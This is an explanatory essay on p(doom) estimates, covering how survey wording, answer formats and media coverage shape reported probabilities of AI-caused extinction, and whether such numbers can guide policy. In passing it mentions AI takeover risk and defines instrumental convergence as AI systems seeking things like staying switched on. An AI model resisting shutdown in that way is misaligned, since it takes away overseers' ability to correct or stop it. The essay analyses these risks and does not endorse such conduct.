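Critics asked whose policy the question meant, since a UN treaty, a US regulation and an agreement among the leading laboratories are very different. One also asked why a single policy should be sufficient when several weaker ones might work together, and another reader replied that "X and Y" is also a policy. The critic who raised this objection added that a person's preferred policy, like their p(doom), follows from their beliefs about AI, so listeners still have to ask about those beliefs. The question might be more useful for building a political coalition than for understanding why people disagree.

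The word "prevent" caused the longest argument. Any real policy leaves some chance of extinction, and the question doesn't specify whether 10% or 1% would be low enough. One reader thought this objection was pedantic. If someone asks how to fix a door, "replace the broken hinge" is a good answer, and nobody needs the probability that it will work. The critic of the wording replied that fixing doors is much easier than predicting the future, and that a closer comparison would be asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. The critic would rather ask which policies best support peace, and how, and saw no virtue in doing only the minimum.

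The replacement question also takes more work to answer, because many people have at least a vague p(doom) but few have a minimum policy in mind. It presupposes that preventing extinction is a job for policy. The post that reproduces the thread proposes a smaller change, separating the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall chance of doom. A commenter objected that developers will use different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first number could greatly overstate the risk, and people would inevitably quote it as a forecast.

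### Declining to answer

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it, because he wasn't particularly confident in his answer. He added that when interviewers routinely ask for quick guesses, people come to think the guesses are more important than they are.

His second reason applies even to people who are confident. A researcher might talk for an hour about how to detect deception in AI models, but if the interviewer ends by asking for a percentage, that percentage is likely to become the headline. If the researcher refuses to give one, some listeners may take the refusal for modesty and others for evasion, and they can't tell from it alone whether the researcher's estimate is 1% or 70%.

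### The case for asking

Liron Shapira makes the best-known defence of the question. He accepts much of the criticism and estimates that a guest's answer may give him only about one bit of information. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If exactly a third of his guests fell outside the range from 10% to 90%, which is close to the share he reports, the average answer would contain

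(1/3) × log₂(3) + (2/3) × log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.92 bits,

so "about one bit" is almost literally correct.

He considers it a "high-order bit", like the first digit of a price. A buyer who misreads the 9 in $9,371 makes a much worse mistake than one who misreads the 1. In the debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, Tegmark's answer was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, so the audience learned that they disagreed about the size of the danger as well as about policy. The example also shows that one bit is not quite enough. Both answers fall outside Shapira's range, so a listener who learned only that would put the two men in the same group.

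When Shapira describes values like 0.1% as "crazy", the question starts to work as a test of membership. A critic replied that sanity depends on how people form their beliefs, not which beliefs they hold. Someone could reach 0.1% through careful reasoning, or 50% by copying a friend. Shapira can still fairly use a guest's number to decide what to ask next, as long as he doesn't judge the guest by it.

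Another defence of the term, from people who have talked to AI safety researchers, is that asking for a p(doom) usually gets a researcher's real view, even from those who begin by complaining about the term. The researchers can seem surprisingly cheerful, so a visitor might think they are optimistic when some of them think humanity is most likely doomed. They rarely volunteer this, because they have said it many times before, don't want to sound like propagandists or find their technical work more interesting. If the visitor asks how high the risk is, they say "high", which doesn't show how likely they think doom is, because a climate scientist would say the same about climate change.

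This is a strong argument for asking in private, where the visitor can follow up. It also answers the complaint that a number is no clearer than "I'm worried about AI". Both are vague, but only the number distinguishes a researcher who fears an unlikely disaster from one who expects to die in it. Critics respond that everyone recognises "I'm worried" as vague, while "40%" sounds precise, so people may not notice that they mean different things by it. Some also dislike the joking tone of "p(doom)" because they doubt that anyone would turn the probability of a genocide into a catchphrase.

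### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

In September 2026, the public heard the term very differently from researchers. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The quoted passage contains no percentage, but Evan Hubinger gave one in his reply, saying that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

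Some details changed as others repeated this estimate. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's deadline correctly but then restates it as "by 2030", perhaps because of Coxon's "end of the decade". Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and only about 4% by the end of 2030. Reaching 10% by then would require more than twice the yearly risk. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, attributes the estimate to Coxon and says Hubinger agreed, but the figure was Hubinger's.

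Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, restated the number in terms any parent would understand, as a greater than one-in-ten chance that a newborn will die because of AI before middle school. He considers it irresponsible to make such a claim without extraordinary evidence. As a student, he and some friends played a prank on a lab full of people writing term papers, telling them that a virus was spreading through their computers. People panicked and lost work, and some didn't believe the students when they confessed. Cantrill concluded that experts must be especially careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to trust them on technical matters. He also worries that the number of frightened experts comes to be treated as evidence, even if many of them are frightened because other experts are.

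The comparison with the prank is partly unfair, since Cantrill knew there was no virus and accepts that Coxon's fear is probably real. But his point about trust doesn't depend on the two cases being alike in that way. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes a similar argument about the percentage itself. When journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from someone who leads alignment science at Anthropic, they assume an expert has based it on data. But Hubinger graduated from college in 2019, and no field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain publicly how things could go wrong, but without "a made-up probability". Shendruk likewise thinks a famous expert's number rests on reputation, and calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". These critics are right that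 a job title can make a personal guess sound like a measurement, though whether such estimates have enough basis to guide policy is a separate dispute.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) suggests that people may make forecasts to make small talk, attract attention, improve their reputation or help someone reach a decision. He retells the story of a court astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. When asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said it would come three days before the king's, which gave Louis a reason to keep him alive. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom)s is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI.

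Many people suspected that Hubinger was trying to sell something. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios found that people widely saw his post as either a public-relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing". Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is. Ball calls the danger a story that the industry itself has imposed, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The computer scientist Cal Newport used a more hostile interpretation as a title, *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*.

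The evidence for a marketing plan is weak. Coxon had just resigned, and he insisted that his warning was not a stunt. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Leading researchers had given similar estimates for years before the listing, and a company would be unlikely to advertise that "we do not yet have a plan." Sean Goedecke describes a common belief that explains why people keep building a technology they fear this much. Many researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop all its rivals, so those who think they can build a safe one feel they must do so before someone builds a dangerous one. A sincere warning can still help a company's sales, and listeners who distrust the industry can't tell from a percentage whether the speaker is sincere.

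Leaving out the number, as Gold advises, would make the warning sound less scientific, though not necessarily less frightening. Coxon's post warned in words and reached a huge audience.

### Christiano's "high risk"

Paul Christiano had mostly described the risk in words rather than numbers that autumn. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He opened his November lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. It gives an event and a deadline but no probability. Field (2026) quoted it in *'Sock puppets'*, along with his remark about "meaningful risks" in the next six to twelve months, and included no probability for either.

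Field's readers would have learned that Christiano was alarmed, but they could reasonably have taken "high" to mean 10% or 60%. Some people would call even a 2% chance of losing control of the world high. In the lecture, Christiano acknowledged that it was hard to say what counts as a high risk, then gave his coin-flip estimate for development at full speed. Patel had to ask him directly to find out roughly what he meant by "meaningful", just as the cheerful researchers had to be asked.

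Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which compares two orders of magnitude. The midpoint between 1% and 10% by ratio is about 3%, so someone who believed 5% could have said the same thing. Constantin's headline turned this into "about 10%". The next day, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) used a different figure in its headline, one that assumes AI companies fail to take proactive steps. A reader who saw only the two figures might have thought that Christiano's estimate had risen fivefold in a day.

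Christiano also tried to limit the authority of his estimate by stressing on the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Constantin's headline called him an OpenAI board member, and the line below it said that he spoke only for himself.

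## How do survey answers change with the question?

Reporters changed the meaning of Christiano's estimates by quoting them without their conditions. Survey researchers choose the event, the deadline and the form of the answer, so their wording can affect the numbers before a journalist sees them.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI four times since 2016. In October 2023 it emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results of a 2024 round were "coming soon", and that line was unchanged in June 2026. The latest answers she discusses there are from 2023, so they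 predate three years of very fast progress.

### Two headlines from one question

Grace and her colleagues asked people to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence." Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The researchers gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of the first and human extinction as an example of the last. Each of the 2,704 respondents therefore gave an outcome distribution like Maya's.

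A newspaper could accurately report the answers under either of these headlines:

> "Two in three AI researchers think superhuman AI is more likely to be good for humanity than bad"

> "Most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI ends in a disaster like human extinction"

Of the respondents, 68% were optimistic and 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone who read only one of these figures might think AI researchers were relaxed about their work, or frightened of it, depending on which figure they saw. But 48% of the optimists also gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents belong to both groups.

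Among respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. If the researchers had asked only for p(doom), they would have learned how likely respondents thought a disaster was, but not how likely they thought a good outcome was.

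### Medians and means

The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

A few very high answers can pull a survey's mean well above its median. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 30%. The median is 5%, and the mean is 45 ÷ 5 = 9%. If the most worried person had said 80% instead of 30%, the mean would have been 19% and the median would still have been 5%. No answer can be low enough to balance the very high ones, because most answers are already low and nobody can answer below zero.

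The choice of statistic also affects whether opinion seems to have changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% both times. A journalist could use the mean to report that researchers' fears had fallen by about a third, or the median to report that they had not changed. AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six between the surveys, but the 2023 respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to the full group, so the expansion probably doesn't explain the fall.

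The median better reflects what an ordinary researcher thinks, but the mean is more useful to someone who has no idea which researcher to believe. If you were going to adopt the view of a respondent picked at random, the mean would be your probability of an extremely bad outcome before you learned who it was. A few very worried people can raise the mean a lot, which is appropriate if they are as likely to be right as anyone else.

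Medians cause another problem when people report a whole distribution. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers about the same five outcomes. Grace and colleagues list the medians:

| Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| Good on balance | 27% |
| Roughly neutral | 16% |
| Bad on balance | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 2% |

These five medians add up to 75% without anyone having made a mistake, because each can come from a different person. Together, they may not describe anyone's view. As an extreme example, suppose three people divide 100% among good, mixed and bad outcomes, and each gives 90% to a different outcome and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 5%, so the three medians add up to only 15%.

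Zhang's figures add up to 75%. Scaling them up to 100% would raise "extremely bad" to 2.7%, but perhaps none of the 524 people held the resulting distribution. Mean answers add up to 100% without scaling, as long as each person's answers do.

### Asking about extinction directly

Later in the survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned each person to answer one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

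| Cause and deadline in the question | People who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity. The answer to the second question should therefore be no higher than the answer to the first, but the median answer was twice as high. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions, but two random samples drawn from the same group of researchers should still have given consistent answers.

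The difference is smaller than the medians make it look. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say 7% or 8%. The share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but because it passed the halfway point, the median moved from 5% to 10%. With groups of this size, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

AI Impacts concludes only that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk, which holds despite this inconsistency. If the typical researcher gives 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years, they should give at least 5% to one with no deadline.

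None of the three questions is about extinction alone, and Grace acknowledges that the survey doesn't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in about other dangers, and her impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those. A news report that shortens the result to a "5% risk of extinction" could therefore overstate how likely researchers think extinction is.

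Wording made a much bigger difference when the researchers asked about dates. On average, respondents who were asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For those asked about occupations, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the researchers don't know why they were 69 years apart. They had told only the first group to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. They had also asked the second group about particular jobs first, which may have made people think of more obstacles.

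The estimates also depended on whether the question asked for years or probabilities. Some people received a list of probabilities, such as 50%, and said how many years it would take to reach each one. Others received a list of years and gave a probability for each. The first group's estimates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

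These differences also affect any p(doom) with a deadline. Suppose someone thinks such machines have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after they arrive. If the machines have a 50% chance of arriving by a given year, the risk of catastrophe by that year is 5%. With this survey's dates, that year would be 2047 if the person had thought about tasks and 2116 if they had thought about occupations.

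### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates. When it first asked them for percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for AI causing it.

A follow-up survey gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

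| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. A government might make preventing extinction its highest priority if it believed the percentages, but might reasonably ignore the problem if it believed the lower figures.

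It isn't clear which answers are closer to what people really thought. Percentages usually describe things that might well happen, such as rain or an election win, so a person who wants to say "very unlikely" may choose 2% or 5% without considering much smaller numbers. But the examples could have pushed answers too low. The median respondent to the follow-up survey thought extinction from AI by 2100 was only a third as likely as a given newborn becoming president, and probably few people had carefully compared the two.

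The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered. A reader of the findings suggested testing them separately. One group would give percentages after seeing tiny probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would use "1 in X" after seeing only more common events, such as a die landing on five. If the first group still gave tiny probabilities, the examples would be the likely cause.

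AI researchers also gave percentages, so the same problem might affect their answers, but AI Impacts doubts that it does. Someone who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave answers of 10% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant minute probabilities. Researchers who had thought more about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest, although they had probably had more chances to compare extinction with other unlikely events. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, only one survey has found such a large effect.

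The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates gave 5% in one format and less than one in a million in the other, which is exactly the behavior that is supposed to be hard to explain. A better reason to expect a smaller effect among AI researchers is that they are more used to numbers. The last argument is also inconclusive, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

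The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked experts and superforecasters for their estimates, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). An employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said that the size of the effect on the public had surprised the staff. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% estimate would become about 1 in 33,000.

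Small probabilities are difficult to measure in any format. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. Asking about extinction in a survey may therefore raise the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to check whether good forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. It also considered asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, say, a lightning strike, so that they wouldn't have to come up with a number without a reference point.

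### How a list of outcomes can affect the answers

A person who gives a distribution over outcomes has to divide the future into categories, and psychologists have found that the choice of categories affects the probabilities people assign.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on, and a last one for "all other problems". On average, people attributed about 8% of failures to this last branch. Another group saw the diagram with several of the named branches removed. Those problems now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only about 14%. They mostly left the problems they couldn't see on the diagram out of their estimates, and professional mechanics made much the same mistake.

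Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person at the time. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) is the support for its alternative, the person's probability for A is

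s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

According to the theory, describing an event in more detail can also add to its support, because the details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. In one experiment, students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and their average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate answers for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%.

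The same could happen with AI. Suppose that "AI goes well" has a support of 4 for someone and "AI goes badly" has a support of 1, so their probability of a bad outcome is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the question then replaces "AI goes badly" with "an AI takeover", "a war fought with AI weapons" and "a permanent dictatorship", and these have supports of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the total support for bad outcomes is 2. The person's probability rises to 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. Support theory might also explain why more researchers gave at least 10% when the question mentioned an inability to control AI, if that difference was not due to chance.

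Craig Fox and his colleagues later studied a related tendency called partition dependence. In a 2003 experiment, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. One version of the question made people think of two possibilities, that Sunday would be hotter than every other day or that it would not. Another drew attention to all seven days that could be the hottest. People gave higher probabilities in the first version. They seemed to start by dividing the probability equally among the possibilities they had in mind, which gives Sunday one half in the first version and one seventh in the second. They then seemed to adjust too little for what they knew about the weather.

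Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people are less prone to this when they know more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis are still prone to it. AI researchers know a lot about AI, but perhaps not about its long-term effects on civilisation.

In the AI Impacts survey, an equal division among the five outcomes would give each one 20%. If respondents start there and adjust too little, they will overestimate any outcome they consider less likely than that, including "extremely bad". As a rough model, suppose that a fraction w of each answer comes from the equal division and the rest comes from the person's real belief:

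answer = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief.

If w is 0.1, someone who answers 5% believes the probability is 3.3%. If w is 0.2, they believe it is 1.25%. The effect could therefore be large for people who gave low answers and small for those who answered near 20%.

Asking about extinction directly doesn't avoid the problem, because an equal division between the two possible outcomes gives each 50%. With w at 0.1, a person who believes the probability is 3.3% would answer 5% on the five-outcome list but 8% to the direct question. With w at 0.2, a person who believes it is 1.25% would answer 5% on the list and 11% to the direct question.

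The share of people who gave at least a 10% chance was 38% for "extremely bad" on the list, and between 41% and 51% for the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. The list's share was lower even though "extremely bad" can include other disasters and the list question assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The list may therefore inflate estimates of the worst outcome, but by less than a direct question does.

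This evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of question differ in other ways. For example, some people may think AI could disempower humanity and the result still not be extremely bad. AI Impacts also gave everyone the same list. A better test would randomly give some people a list with one "bad" category and others a list with three kinds of bad outcome, then compare the totals. The same uncertainty applies to any survey in which people divide 100% among outcomes, including the scenario question on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. Researchers can at least report the exact list they used, so that readers don't assume people already held these probabilities before seeing it.

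### How much depends on who answers

Even with identical wording, different groups give very different answers. The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half of them experts. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
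| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median of 3% was about eight times the superforecasters'. The confidence intervals show roughly how much each median might have varied if the institute had recruited other people of the same kind. The AI experts' interval is so wide that the true median for such experts could plausibly be close to the superforecasters' or three times as high as 3%.

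The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and didn't count disempowerment. The AI experts' 3% is therefore compatible with the higher medians in the AI Impacts survey, which included disempowerment. One reader suspected that many forecasters had imagined the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. If so, even the tournament's figures could be too high for extinction under its definition.

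The institute's recruiting may have widened the gap between the groups. According to the tournament report, as quoted by a reader of Morris, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts in the tournament may therefore have been more worried about AI than experts in general.

The participants spent four months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading each other, but neither side changed the other's mind much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In line with this, the participants who were most worried about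 AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that people who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly. A reader therefore can't use these results to decide between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

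The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. This is some reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI development, but four such results are weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

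The Forecasting Research Institute also had educated members of the public answer the short-term questions. Their average score was about what one would expect from a tournament participant near the bottom 3%. This gives some support to the view that the "1 in X" result among college graduates may not apply to experts, although forecasting prices or test scores is a different skill from expressing tiny probabilities.

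People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers than AI researchers do. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer, 5%, was also the median among AI researchers in 2023 for AI causing extinction or disempowerment, whether within 100 years or at any time.

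The summit's 25% and the 3% from AI experts in the XPT are different people's answers to different questions. The summit's question included disempowerment and did not require AI to be the cause. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's humans were gone, so the two would probably give different numbers for the same future.

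The summit invited leaders in the field of existential risk, so it was likely to attract people who think the danger is high. A critic complained that the guest list also favoured one intellectual circle and that organisers had recommended reading from some of its central members. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their views earlier or had answered before reading much of the material. Researchers who surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about AI extinction had to consider a similar problem, because people choose which talks to attend.

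The AI Impacts survey is less vulnerable to self-selection by worried researchers because its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. About 15% of the people it contacted took part, and 95% of those finished. Only around 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who had thought about this only a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Worried researchers may have been more eager to reply, but AI Impacts can fairly say that they don't account for the 5% median.

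In a 2025 study, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to see whether their familiarity with AI safety ideas was related to their views. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. The experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such concepts. Most of the experts still agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so experts can take the danger seriously without knowing the field's vocabulary.

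Field's results could mean that learning about AI safety makes people more worried, or that worried people are more likely to learn about it. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing some experts to read the main arguments, then comparing their answers with those of the other experts. Without such a test, a sceptic can say that safety specialists give high estimates because they were already afraid when they chose the field, and a specialist can dismiss low estimates as coming from people who haven't heard the arguments. The XPT makes the specialist's objection less convincing, because the superforecasters spent months hearing those arguments and hardly changed their minds.

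## Are these probabilities well enough grounded to guide policy?

A government can't wait for superforecasters and safety specialists to agree, so it has to decide how much weight to give their estimates. Even people who give an estimate can have little confidence in it. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

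Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should give these probabilities no weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise and don't mind if companies use them. They object to governments using them on grounds of legitimacy, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, many people would lose something they value, and an expert's estimate of 10% would do little to explain why.

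### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail here.

A forecaster can start from past frequencies. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but an insurer can tolerate that much variation. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, argues that even unusual political events belong to some reference class. No country had left the euro when Greece was at risk of doing so, but a forecaster could group a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or with other withdrawals from international agreements.

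People have suggested estimating the probability of extinction caused by AI from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) considers the analogy between AI and intelligent species and lists reasons to doubt it. One is that superhuman AI may differ in kind from any species, including humans.

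Alternatively, a forecaster can derive the probability from a model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones happen from the way frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and politics, and nobody has a comparable model of those. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but that doesn't show whether people could control it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out what the field still has to solve.

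Narayanan and Kapoor think the remaining option, expert judgement, only hides the problem, because an expert's intuition also needs past cases or a theory behind it. They point to the spread of answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The forecasters' written explanations contained no special models. They speculated, for example, that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

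### Can a good record replace an explanation?

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a number but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting elections wouldn't make anyone believe an unexplained forecast that aliens will land within a year. They consider AI catastrophe about as different from elections as an alien landing is.

They also argue that ordinary scoring can't catch people who exaggerate small risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives an event's true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, G's habit affects one question in a hundred. On those questions it costs G roughly 0.01 points under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, so the average cost is about

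0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points per question.

Luck changes the scores by far more than this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

The number is so large mainly because nearly all of the questions are about events that aren't rare. A test designed to catch exaggeration would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the forecaster has probably been exaggerating. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore too pessimistic about detecting exaggeration. Their point about elections and aliens still holds, because someone could be accurate about 300 rare floods and bankruptcies and still be wrong about AI.

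Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are generally too high. They argue that people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't discuss reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom.

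Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if governments did use these numbers, they should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because people trained in forecasting have often beaten specialists. Events since 2024 have weakened that advice, at least on the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were further off than AI experts, as they had been in the tournament.

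### Same evidence, different numbers

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post from 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from opposite premises. Its author likes subjective probabilities and assumes that forecasters reason perfectly. The post argues that p(doom) is not "canonical", its term for a probability on which reasonable people with the same evidence would nearly agree, whatever theory they started from. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical, because each new observation of an orbit rules out some possibilities for everyone.

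In an invented example, Dana and Eli are each considering two theories of AI. The chance of catastrophe is 90% if the "dangerous" theory is true and 1% if the "safe" one is. Dana thinks the dangerous theory is nine times as likely as the safe one, and Eli thinks the reverse.

- Dana: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 81%
- Eli: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1% ≈ 10%

To learn from new evidence, Dana and Eli should each multiply their odds on the dangerous theory by how much more likely the evidence is under that theory than under the safe one. Evidence 1,000 times as likely under the dangerous theory would move Dana's odds from 9:1 to 9,000:1 and Eli's from 1:9 to about 111:1. Their probabilities of catastrophe would then be 90% and 89%. But if another few years of impressive products and no catastrophe are equally likely under both theories, their probabilities will still be 81% and 10% after those years.

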